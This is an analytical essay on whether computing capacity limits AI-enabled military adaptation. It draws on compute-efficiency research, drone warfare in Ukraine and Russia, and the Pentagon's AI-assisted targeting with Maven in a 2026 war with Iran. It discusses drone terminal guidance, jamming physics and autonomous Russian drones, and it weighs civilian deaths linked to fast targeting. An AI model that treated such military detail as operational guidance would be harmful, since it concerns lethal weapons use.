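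A single final run accounts for a small part of an AI company's spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note from Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. The 29-day run in the table uses about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost around $210 million, about 2 per cent of that quarter's spending. The rest covers everything from failed experiments to answering customers' questions. No company publishes a full breakdown. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example disclosure with illustrative figures, in which 64 per cent of capacity goes to research on making models more capable and 19 per cent to serving customers.

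How much faster research goes with more chips depends on how well chips can stand in for people. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

*L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *R*<sup>0.45</sup>,

where *L* is research labour, by people or AI, and *R* is the computing available for experiments. Doubling *R* alone makes progress 37 per cent faster, and ten times the computing makes it 2.8 times as fast. Researchers need computing to find out which ideas work, and computing is wasted if nobody has ideas worth testing.

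This formula supports the compute-first view much more than Amdahl's law does, because it sets no ceiling on the gains from computing, and enough extra computing can make up for any shortage of researchers. That seems a fair approximation for an AI company that can always run another experiment, but it fits an army less well. However many experiments an army runs, it still needs someone to approve a software change, and it cannot record a jammer that the enemy has not yet switched on.

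### The same ability from less computing

The same number of operations also produces a more capable model each year, as developers find better methods. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Outsiders had often assumed much larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in what models can do.

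The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practise tasks and are scored. A commenter there replies that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the same post.

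The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls about sixfold a year. The researchers put 179 models on one scale of ability using their scores on 38 tests. To estimate how much ability extra computing adds, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training method. They attributed any further improvement among leading models to better algorithms and data.

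If that rate held, a result that took 100,000 chips running for a month this year would take about 17,000 next year and 2,800 the year after. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would reach the leader's present level in about 15 months. But estimates for the three Llama families differed widely, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The weaker developer would reach that level in seven months at the top of the range and never at the bottom.

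The weaker developer must also know the better methods, which companies have reason to keep secret. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their figures, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in remarks reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If Anthropic is right, two countries with equal numbers of chips could have quite unequal AI capacity, and a count of datacentres would not show the difference.

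Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, but say they lack the data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds evidence against that assumption. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of that period from small models, one by one and in combination, and measured how much more computing the models needed. After adding estimates for innovations they did not test, they could account for less than a 100-fold improvement at small scale.

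Most of the missing improvement seems to come from methods that help more as models grow. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at reaching a fairly easy standard of text prediction, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The largest models Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for frontier scale are extrapolations. Their small-scale measurements, which are the ones that apply to small military models, are more secure. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5 times a year, compared with 2.5 times in the older estimate.

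Drone software mostly works with images, though, and the record for images is somewhat better. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing needed to match a landmark image classifier of 2012 fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. None of these rates makes much difference to the army retraining a detector, because cutting training from 50 minutes to 30 won't bring the update to the front any sooner.

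At the frontier, it matters whether better methods replace chips or make them more valuable. The sixfold estimate suggests that they replace chips, since a country that falls behind in hardware can soon do what the leader did. But if the best new methods work only in very large training runs, the country with the most chips gains most from each discovery. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough training computing to exploit them. Progress then stops if the supply of chips stops growing, even if AI systems are inventing the algorithms. The paper adds that researchers facing a long chip shortage might concentrate on methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The gains measured so far come from an industry whose computing grew every year, so they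 may be a poor guide to what a country could achieve after years without new chips.

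## What the war in Ukraine shows about the speed of adaptation

Ukraine and Russia have been adapting to each other since February 2022, so their war provides real adaptation cycles to use in place of some of the hypothetical ones. The war also tests the compute-first view. Russia is far behind in frontier AI and short of advanced chips, so it should have adapted slowly if computing capacity set the pace.

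### How long the changes take

Software and tactics can change within days. Kaluderovic writes that if a technique works on Monday, Russian forces may counter it by Friday, and Ukrainian drone units may have adapted it again by the following Monday. She offers this as an illustration of the tempo and gives no measurements.

*Mass Precision Strike*, a 2024 paper by Justin Bronk and Jack Watling for RUSI, a London defence think tank, concludes that a drone system needs updates to its software, behavioural logic, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to stay effective. The airframe can stay the same. Radios and sensors usually take longer to update than software, because someone has to find and fit the parts.

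Russia changed the hardware of the V2U, a small attack drone, during 2025. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July contained modems for mobile-phone networks. Those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other outside link, so no operator could have been steering them. Russia made the switch in roughly three to five months, although its engineers may have started work on it earlier.

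A complete redesign can take years. When the war began, the American company Skydio was selling a drone that used fixed radio frequencies, because it was built to US military requirements that assumed little jamming. Russian jammers defeated it. CSIS reports that Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while they developed a replacement.

Organisations also change slowly. In 2022 a Russian entrepreneur founded Project Archangel, a volunteer network that trains drone pilots. Russia's defence ministry took until August 2024 to set up Rubicon, a combined combat unit and training centre partly modelled on it. Russia created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2025, and the branch's academy may not open until 2027. Ukraine has also reorganised its force, which the Australian Army Research Centre describes as having roughly one drone platoon or company in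 each battalion and a drone battalion in each brigade.

| What changed | Example | Time | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics and software | A technique fails and crews replace it | Days | Illustration |
| An AI model | Zvook learns the sound of a new weapon | About a week | Developers' estimate |
| Software, sensors and radios | A drone system stays effective | 6–12 weeks | Recommended interval |
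| Onboard hardware | Russia removes the V2U's modem | 3–5 months | Dates of interception |
| A whole drone | Skydio replaces its fixed-frequency model | Up to two years | Company's account |
| Organisation | Russia copies a volunteer drone school | About two years | Founding dates |

RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, by Watling and his colleague Nick Reynolds, found that both sides adapted continuously during 2024. Its introduction, reprinted in *Evolución táctica de las operaciones durante el tercer año de la guerra*, describes substantial changes in forces, equipment and tactics between the first, second and third years. An army can therefore update its drones several times before it changes the way its brigades fight.

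These figures measure different things, and none of the studies measured how long each stage of a cycle takes, but the figures allow a rough check on how much computing matters. Retraining the small detector from the earlier estimate takes 50 minutes on one chip, less than 0.1 per cent of a six-week cycle. Training 200 trial versions would take one chip a week, a sixth of the cycle, but ten chips would finish in 17 hours. A week of experiments would not fit into a cycle that runs from Monday to Friday. The units with the fastest cycles therefore have the most use for extra chips, though ten would be enough for this job.

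### From jamming to onboard vision

The most common drones in the war are small first-person-view (FPV) quadcopters, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer transmits on the same frequencies and drowns out the pilot's commands. The jammer has a large advantage near the target, because a radio signal weakens roughly with the square of distance. If the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 200 metres away, the jammer needs only about 1/2,500 of the pilot's transmitting power to match the pilot's signal. Russian units use portable jammers to protect the 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment.

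Better radios are one way to counter jamming. Bronk and Watling describe radios that hop rapidly between frequencies and groups of drones that relay commands to one another. But some specialised jammers can follow the hopping, and the most jam-resistant radios are too expensive for single-use drones.

Terminal guidance removes the need for a radio link at the end of the flight. The pilot selects a target before the drone enters the jammed area, and software on the drone finds the same object in each video frame and steers towards it. A module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, runs one algorithm to track the target and another to control the flight, while a neural network refines the target's outline. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses a 300-metre jammed zone in about 11 seconds, so the software only has to keep the drone on target for that long, and the pilot can do everything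 else.

Steckler puts the module's price at $300 per drone in 2026, while CSIS put it at $50 to $100 in March 2025. Neither source explains the difference, but the higher price might be for a newer version.

CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The figures come from a study based on interviews, and no published trial records the number of flights, the weather or the strength of the jamming. A drone counts as successful if it arrives within a "reasonable radius", even if the target survives. Highly skilled pilots told CSIS that they reached 30 to 50 per cent without autonomous navigation, so they have much less to gain from it.

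Even a much smaller improvement could justify the module. Suppose a drone costs *D*, the module costs *c*, and a share *p* of drones arrive without it. Adding the module lowers the cost of each arrival if the new success rate exceeds

*p*(1 + *c*/*D*).

For an assumed $500 drone with a $300 module, a pilot who succeeds 15 per cent of the time needs to reach 24 per cent to justify the extra cost. A pilot who already succeeds 40 per cent of the time needs to reach 64 per cent. The module is therefore probably worth buying for novices even if the reported gain is badly exaggerated, but whether it is worth buying for the best pilots depends on the actual gain.

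Defenders have responded with smoke, heat-masking cloaks, and plywood or inflatable decoys. Smoke can hide a target from any camera. A decoy has to fool the pilot if the drone uses terminal guidance, which follows whatever the pilot selected. Automatic target recognition finds targets itself, and Bronk and Watling warn that image recognition is vulnerable to decoys and camouflage unless a human or outside data assists it. For this reason, Ukrainian developers frequently retrain their recognition models on new footage.

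Until then, the sequence had required cameras, cheap chips, programmers and people to fit the modules. Retraining also requires labelled footage and some computing, and the enemy can then change the camouflage again.

Russia went further with the V2U, which searches for its own targets. It has no radio link to jam, but this also means nobody can correct its mistakes. CSIS's report on Russia describes how, in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together.

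### The solution that needed no AI

Both armies can also defeat jamming without AI. Steckler reports that a growing number of drones trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so radio jamming cannot interrupt them and hills do not block the signal. However, the cable's weight leaves less capacity for explosives and shortens the flight, and the pilot still has to fly the drone all the way to the target.

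Onboard vision is more attractive for a heavy warhead or a long flight. On shorter flights against well-camouflaged troops, a fibre-optic drone lets its operator watch the target until impact. An army without AI chips or training data could therefore still have adapted to jamming, although it would have had fewer options.

### Whether data or chips were scarcer

Ukraine collects its battlefield data mainly through DELTA, a system that combines drone video, photographs, sound and text reports on a shared digital map. DELTA receives tens of terabytes a day. Twenty terabytes is equivalent to about 4,400 hours of high-definition video at ten megabits per second.

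A large archive of training footage can quickly lose its value. In 2022 the Avengers team trained its models on footage from fixed cameras beside major roads used by Russian columns. Russian forces then withdrew from northern Ukraine, and traffic elsewhere largely stopped. The team now needed models for drone footage, in which vehicles appear at many sizes and angles. More chips could not have made the old footage useful, and nobody had yet labelled enough of the drone footage.

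The team found that several small models, each trained for a particular type of footage, were more accurate than one general model. A drone manufacturer can now ask for video that matches its product's altitude, camera and resolution, and train a model inside the ministry's protected environment. The Brave1 Dataroom offers vetted companies a similar arrangement. Companies can therefore use combat footage without gathering it themselves, and the ministry does not have to hand over its secrets.

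Allied companies want access for the same reason. Quantum Systems, a German manufacturer with more than 500 reconnaissance drones in Ukraine, planned to train its target-recognition software on Ukrainian data. In July 2025, Ukraine also invited Western manufacturers to test equipment in combat through the Test in Ukraine programme. Such companies can rent chips at home, but they depend on Ukraine for footage of Russian tanks under anti-drone nets.

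Ukraine did run short of computing for one task. DELTA's video service reserves AI analysis of recorded footage for the hardest cases, such as small objects filmed from high altitude, because the analysis uses so much computing. As a rough estimate, running the small detector from the earlier table on every frame of those 4,400 hours would take about one H100 working continuously at the assumed speed. If difficult footage needed ten times the computing and the chips ran at a tenth of that speed, it would take about 110 H100s. A ministry at war might struggle to spare that many, but they would be only about a thousandth of the cluster in the frontier example.

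Relevant, labelled data for training drone software seems to have been scarcer than chips, but a lack of chips did limit how much of the drones' footage could be reviewed.

Ukraine's use of Western clouds complicates this conclusion. Companies in allied countries gave it access to far more computing than it owned, but nobody has published figures on how much it uses their clouds to train military models. If a country can rent all the computing it needs, chips may seem unimportant only because it never runs short. Russia is a better test of the conclusion because it lacks such access.

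### Russia's adaptation with little computing

Under its national AI strategy, Russia plans to raise its computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop by 2030. An exaflop here means a billion billion operations per second. At full speed, 0.073 exaflops could retrain the small detector in 16 seconds, but a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 43 years. At one exaflop, that run would still take more than three years.

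These times are rough estimates. Supercomputer figures often describe high-precision arithmetic, while AI training can use faster, less precise arithmetic. The official total also probably leaves out many smaller machines, since Yandex's three supercomputers alone would make up about two-thirds of it. Reported shipments through India included servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, which could have added a great deal of capacity. But even several times the official capacity would leave Russia well behind the leading American companies. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) describes Russia as losing ground in supercomputing and language models while concentrating on military uses such as drones that navigate by camera.

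Russian developers avoid much of the cost of training by adapting models that others have published. According to CSIS, the open-weight language models they use include the American Llama, the French Mistral, and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. The V2U drone reportedly uses YOLOv5, a widely available object detector, which runs on a Jetson Orin, one of Nvidia's small computers for robots and drones.

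Russian drones still need foreign chips. CSIS examined a Ukrainian database of parts from captured or destroyed Russian drones and found 705 sensors, processors and memory units that could support AI. US companies made about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory, while Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of all 705 parts. Kaluderovic reports that China supplies about 80 per cent of the critical technologies in Russian drones. Her figure is compatible with the CSIS count because it covers more than AI hardware, and because CSIS counted parts by manufacturer, whose products often reach Russia through China. It matters for export controls that Russia has adapted with few datacentre chips but has depended heavily on small chips from the grey market.

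The Russian company ZALA Aero makes the Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that can wait in the air before diving into a target). Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 per cent, though it had good reason to exaggerate. The defence analyst Branko Ruzic writes in an article for the Army War College that ZALA's engineers respond within weeks when operators report problems with range, explosives or communications.

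AI's contribution to the Lancet's success is uncertain. One operator described a feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. CSIS links it to IRRA, software that ZALA developed for civilian drones monitoring energy sites, fires and floods. But Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of a reported autonomous strike on a naval drone thought a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way. The link to civilian software is still relevant because CSIS finds that Russian companies with both civilian and military customers have integrated AI most successfully. These companies have more data and more opportunities to test.

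The Molniya, a cheaper drone, later overtook the Lancet in numbers. Volunteers working in garages designed it using foam, plywood and civilian electronics, and its use at the front was first reported in May 2024. The state then paid to expand production. In September 2025 observers reported around 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 and 400 of the Lancet. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has basic visual guidance, which follows a moving object that stands out from its background but does not identify it.

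Ukrainian units noticed Russian drone tactics improve abruptly after Rubicon began spreading them. *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the War in Ukraine*, a dispatch from a 2025 research visit, judges that three years of Russian efforts to "learn how to learn better" were by then producing results at the front and in strategy.

This record is strong evidence that an army can adapt its drones quickly without a large national computing capacity. It does not rule out that more computing would have helped Russia, because nobody can observe how the same army would have adapted with more chips. Some Russian ambitions also remain unfulfilled. The V2U may coordinate in small groups by recognising coloured markings on other drones' wings, but CSIS found no evidence that Russia had fielded the larger, centrally directed swarms that one manufacturer had promoted since 2021.

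### Whether scarcity made Russia faster

Ruzic argues that sanctions and shortages helped Russia by forcing it to favour cheap weapons, quick production and testing in combat. Western militaries had enough money to avoid those choices and kept buying small numbers of sophisticated weapons through procedures that take five to ten years. He accepts that scarcity can also weaken a military when it cuts off critical technology or skilled people.

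Scarcity is not enough to produce fast adaptation, as Kronshtadt, another Russian drone manufacturer, shows. It faced the same sanctions as ZALA and relied on state contracts. It promised AI-assisted control and swarms, but Ukraine found its Orion drones easy to shoot down, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. CSIS considers sanctions one of the causes, so scarcity probably harmed Kronshtadt.

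Timing is another problem for the theory. Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014, yet CSIS found that its army was unprepared for mass drone warfare in 2022. Sanctions became much tighter that year, but Russia also began a full-scale war, which gave it daily combat feedback and a strong reason to ignore normal procedures. The war alone could explain the faster adaptation. Ukraine also adapted quickly, and although it had shortages too, it had extensive foreign aid and Western computing.

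Ruzic's account of China further weakens the causal claim. He thinks China may be combining ample resources with rapid fielding, and he recommends that the United States do the same. If a rich country can adopt these habits deliberately, scarcity is at most one reason to adopt them. His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a military short of computing can still adapt quickly if it tolerates failure and learns from its operators.

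He says that Russian engineers make changes in weeks, but elsewhere that adversaries' adaptation cycles last six to 18 months. Both figures could be right if the first refers to modifications and the second to new weapons. But comparing a Russian modification with an entire American procurement programme would greatly exaggerate the difference in speed between the two countries.

### Whether faster adaptation changes the war

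Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that new technology has transformed warfare as much as its enthusiasts claim. In his book *Military Power*, he argues that results depend heavily on how well troops use cover, spread out, combine weapons and defend in depth. In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay on Ukraine, he found that the war's losses and advances resembled those of earlier wars, and that skilful use of forces explained much of the difference between successful and failed attacks.

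*Winning Without Technological Advantage* (Tollast and Watling, 2026) discusses one of Biddle's historical cases, Operation Goodwood, in which British-led forces failed to break through a smaller German force in Normandy in 1944. The historian Max Hastings thought the Germans had better ground weapons, while Biddle found that they had no overall technical advantage and faced overwhelming Allied artillery, armour and airpower. Tollast and Watling conclude that analysts cannot sensibly separate technology from tactics and terrain. It is similarly hard to tell how much of the reported success of guided drones is due to their guidance modules, because the units that received the modules first may also have had better crews.

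Biddle wrote about Ukraine before cheap onboard guidance and fibre-optic drones were common, and both sides have since reorganised their forces around drones. Some of the changes fit his theory, though. Ukrainian units have spread out to survive, an old response to greater firepower. His objection is also compatible with very fast adaptation. If each side answers the other's changes within weeks, neither may gain much ground, though either would suffer badly if it stopped adapting.

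### Whether wider autonomy will need more computing

Most of this evidence comes from drones that people steer for most of the flight. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI-enhanced autonomy, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Use has grown since, and in August 2025 Ukraine's commander-in-chief said that AI was in use "virtually everywhere". But Steckler found in 2026 that the drones still needed at least one human pilot. Training machines to choose their own routes, cooperate and distinguish a surrendering soldier from an armed one would be much harder.

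Kaluderovic expects demand for computing to grow as autonomy spreads. She cites a projection that Ukraine will produce seven million drones in 2026 and argues that rapid experiments and large-scale testing will require far more infrastructure. However, the number of drones is a poor guide to how much computing training requires, because engineers can copy one model to a thousand drones or to seven million. Training needs will grow faster if each drone has to handle many more situations, since developers will need larger models, more data and more simulation. Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data, all from places where its cars are meant to operate, yet the cars still sometimes need help from remote staff.

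Researchers are building models that combine images with language-based reasoning, but Steckler reports that these remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. On a small drone they take far too long to decide, so extra training capacity would not yet make them usable in combat. If engineers can make such models small and fast enough to run on a drone, Russia's shortage of training capacity could begin to slow its adaptation, an effect not yet seen in the war.

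## What the 2026 war with Iran shows about computing and targeting

Russia adapted its drones with little computing of its own, whereas the United States entered its war with Iran with access to the world's most capable AI models and nine years of work on military software to use them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and officials gave much of the credit to the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-assisted software for combining intelligence and managing targets. The public evidence is mostly about how fast staff could process targets, and there is much less on how fast the force could change.

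### What Maven did and where people decided

Project Maven began in 2017, when analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. Its engineers trained computer vision models, which detect and label objects in images, to alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), testimony to Congress by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says the models worked but were not enough, because analysts were still using PowerPoint slides and switching between eight unconnected screens. The team therefore sent engineers to work beside the troops and study how they made decisions, and Maven became a shared display that combines data from many sources.

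Steckler describes computer vision as Maven's main form of AI and frontier language models as a recent addition that streamlined the operators' work. The first of these models was Anthropic's Claude. Stanley speaks of "agentic workflows", in which AI agents pull data together for the people making decisions.

In June government lawyers credited a different model, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Asking a court to dismiss a pollution lawsuit against xAI, they argued that the military version of Grok had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The filing is weak evidence of what Grok contributed. Its figure is about the number of targets that all American forces struck in four days at the campaign's early pace, and its claim fits poorly with a remark by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that the Pentagon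 had relied on a single model before its dispute with Anthropic.

People remained responsible for decisions to strike. Steckler describes the military's present AI as narrow applications that help people process data. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. The Pentagon has not published how many people checked a target or how long they took. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) says that key details, including which decisions the military is automating, remain largely hidden. Stanley's office became the Super Intelligence Office in November. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the office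 to tell the public more.

### Processed targets and strikes

Steckler's figures for Maven's speed come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images. The official said that computer vision raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

American forces struck an average of about 342 targets a day over the 38 days. That is 7 per cent of 5,000, and about a third of the rate credited to computer vision alone. Taken by themselves, these figures suggest that the military could process far more targets than it could attack, and did not need the language model's extra speed.

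The number of targets processed can differ from the number of strikes, though, because processing a target can end in a decision to leave it alone. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that Army leaders wanted units using Maven to make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. Staff may also process the same site several times, for example to check whether an earlier strike destroyed it. If one in fifteen processed targets led to a strike, processing 5,000 a day would produce about 333 strikes, and processing could still have limited the number of strikes.

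More exactly, if staff process *P* targets a day and a share *q* of them are worth striking, the number of strikes cannot exceed the smallest of

*qP*, *A* and *F*,

where *A* is the number that commanders can approve and *F* the number that the available aircraft and missiles can hit. More computing raises *P*. It produces more strikes only when *qP* is the smallest of the three.

Nobody has published *q* or *A*, but the number of flights gives a rough idea of *F*. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, lists more than 11,000 targets and more than 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, or about one target per flight. Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* reports a different count from the White House, of just over 10,200 flights in 38 days. On either count, striking 5,000 targets a day would have taken roughly 4,000 to 5,000 flights a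 day, but the average was between 270 and 380. The ratio is crude because some flights drop no bombs and some missiles come from ships or the ground, but the shortfall is more than tenfold, and datacentres cannot supply the aircraft, crews or bombs needed to close it.

The daily rate also fell as the campaign went on. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CENTCOM put the total at about 6,000 after 13 days and at more than 13,000 on 6 April. These rounded totals give the following approximate rates.

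| Days of the campaign | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–13 | 5,000 | 420 |
| 14–29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| 30–38 | 2,000 | 220 |

The rate fell by almost half between the second week and the sixth. If processing had been the main limit, it should have risen as more staff learned to use Maven. Planners normally prepare much of an opening attack in advance, so the first day is weak evidence of how fast Maven could find new targets. Later, the military began to run short of places to bomb. By July the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted.

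Faster targeting can be valuable even when it does not raise the total number of targets hit. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets had emerged in real time, according to LatestLY. That is about 105 a day. A missile launcher may drive away before staff finish processing it as a target, so faster processing could have let the military hit targets it would otherwise have missed. It is unknown how many of the 4,000 depended on Maven, because there is no comparable campaign without it.

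Stanley testified that Maven cut targeting timelines from days to seconds, and that Central Command cut the time needed to synchronise its targeting from weeks to hours. The first figure may describe a single step and the second the whole process. If so, the whole process still took hours even though one step took only seconds.

### The Pentagon's shortage of computing

In May, a month after the 38 days ended, Stanley told a conference that "compute is a bottleneck". DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation* reports that his biggest fear was now whether the Pentagon could keep up with its own troops' demand for AI, where before it had been the adversary. He said network use had quadrupled and agentic workflows were using 894 million tokens a day. The Pentagon was looking for more capacity at every level of classification.

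Stanley's warning deserves to be taken seriously, even though he was also asking Congress for money that month, because his office runs Maven and can see the demand directly. A shortage would probably be worst during heavy fighting, when the most people send requests at once. If an AI system slows down then and nobody remembers the old procedure, a staff that has reorganised its work around the system could be worse off than one that never had it.

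However, Stanley described staff using models for inference during the war, not training them. He did not say that a lack of chips had delayed the retraining of a model or caused forces to miss a target. His evidence shows that a large military can need a lot of computing to operate, but not that it needs it to adapt.

Another official, James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, did connect the shortage to training. He said in September that the Pentagon cannot use commercial datacentres to train a model on classified data (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A country could therefore have millions of AI chips in commercial datacentres and still be unable to use them to train models on its most valuable military data. Mazol gave no example of a model that was delayed for this reason.

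Three public figures for the Pentagon's token use differ by a factor of 22.

| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 894 million a day | Tokens in agentic workflows during the campaign | Stanley |
| Almost 2 billion a day | Tokens from Grok, across the Pentagon | Government court filing, June |
| 20 billion in a day | Highest daily volume in the first 38 days | SCSP |

The largest figure comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), in the caption to a video arguing that the Pentagon should arrange reserve computing capacity. According to the caption, daily volume rose by 4,425 per cent to a peak of 20 billion tokens, and classified workloads rose by 89 per cent in a month. The caption cites no source for these numbers. They imply that daily volume started at around 440 million tokens and peaked at about 45 times that level.

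SCSP and Stanley could both be right, because a peak is higher than an ordinary day and agentic workflows are only one use of language models. Stanley did not say whether his figure was an average. The Grok figure, which Latitude Media takes from the pollution case, covers one supplier and describes use in June. The 20 billion figure is for the campaign's busiest day, not its normal daily use.

None of these figures includes computer vision, which the Pentagon does not measure in tokens, so they leave out much of Maven's original work. But we can use them to estimate roughly how much hardware the language models needed. At the chip speed assumed earlier for training, a trillion-parameter model would need about 50 chips to process 894 million tokens a day and about 1,200 to process 20 billion. Chips often run much less efficiently when they answer requests. At a tenth of the training speed,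 the model would need roughly 500 chips for the lower volume and 12,000 for the higher.

Even 12,000 would be about a quarter of 1 per cent of the more than five million AI GPUs in the United States. The Pentagon was therefore probably short of hardware approved for secret work and connected to the right networks. Building more commercial datacentres would not fix that unless the Pentagon could also clear some of them for its use.

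Some delays had causes other than chips. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an anonymous official who said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official blamed the lack of features on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, where they could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. In May, Stanley had told Congress that the platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents, so access may vary widely between offices.

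The number of Maven users is also uncertain, though Stanley and Mazol both describe rapid growth. Stanley reported a fourfold increase in users, to more than 50,000, in May. Mazol said Maven already had about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 by September. If Stanley's increase began with the war, their figures conflict, unless one counted user accounts and the other counted people who regularly log in.

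### Errors and civilian deaths

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing 156 civilians, including 120 children. O'Connor reports that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, and that suggested causes include outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

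If outdated intelligence was the main cause, better image recognition might have made no difference, because a model can correctly identify a building while the file on what happens inside it is years old. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often begin with a false assumption that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster. Lewis thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He also says militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent civilian harm.

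At this scale, even a low error rate is serious. If 1 per cent of 13,000 strikes hit the wrong place, that would be 130 mistakes. A military can check targets at high speed if it has enough reviewers. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets a day would take 833 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. At one minute per target, about ten people could do it. A military that buys faster processing without adding reviewers is in effect choosing to spend less time checking each target.

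The United States used Maven in Somalia before the war with Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of that early use for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased when AI entered American targeting, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time. But the finding counts against the assumption that more precise software will automatically make war safer for civilians.

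Defenders of Maven say it improves human judgement. In March Cooper said AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react. Stanley argues that AI can search huge amounts of data faster than any analyst, and often more accurately. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as intended, but their users may have been unable to keep up. Overloaded people also make terrible mistakes without AI, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988. These points are reasonable, but a fair comparison would require error rates for similar strikes with and without Maven, and the Pentagon has published none.

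### Military success and the course of the war

The campaign killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and by 6 April CENTCOM had counted more than 155 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed. Yet in late November, with Khamenei's son in power, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

Steckler concludes that AI made the airstrikes much faster and more numerous, but brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights. He compares the number of strikes to the number of sorties in Vietnam, which reached the hundreds of thousands and turned out to be a poor measure of success. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory and were surprised when the war did not turn out as they expected.

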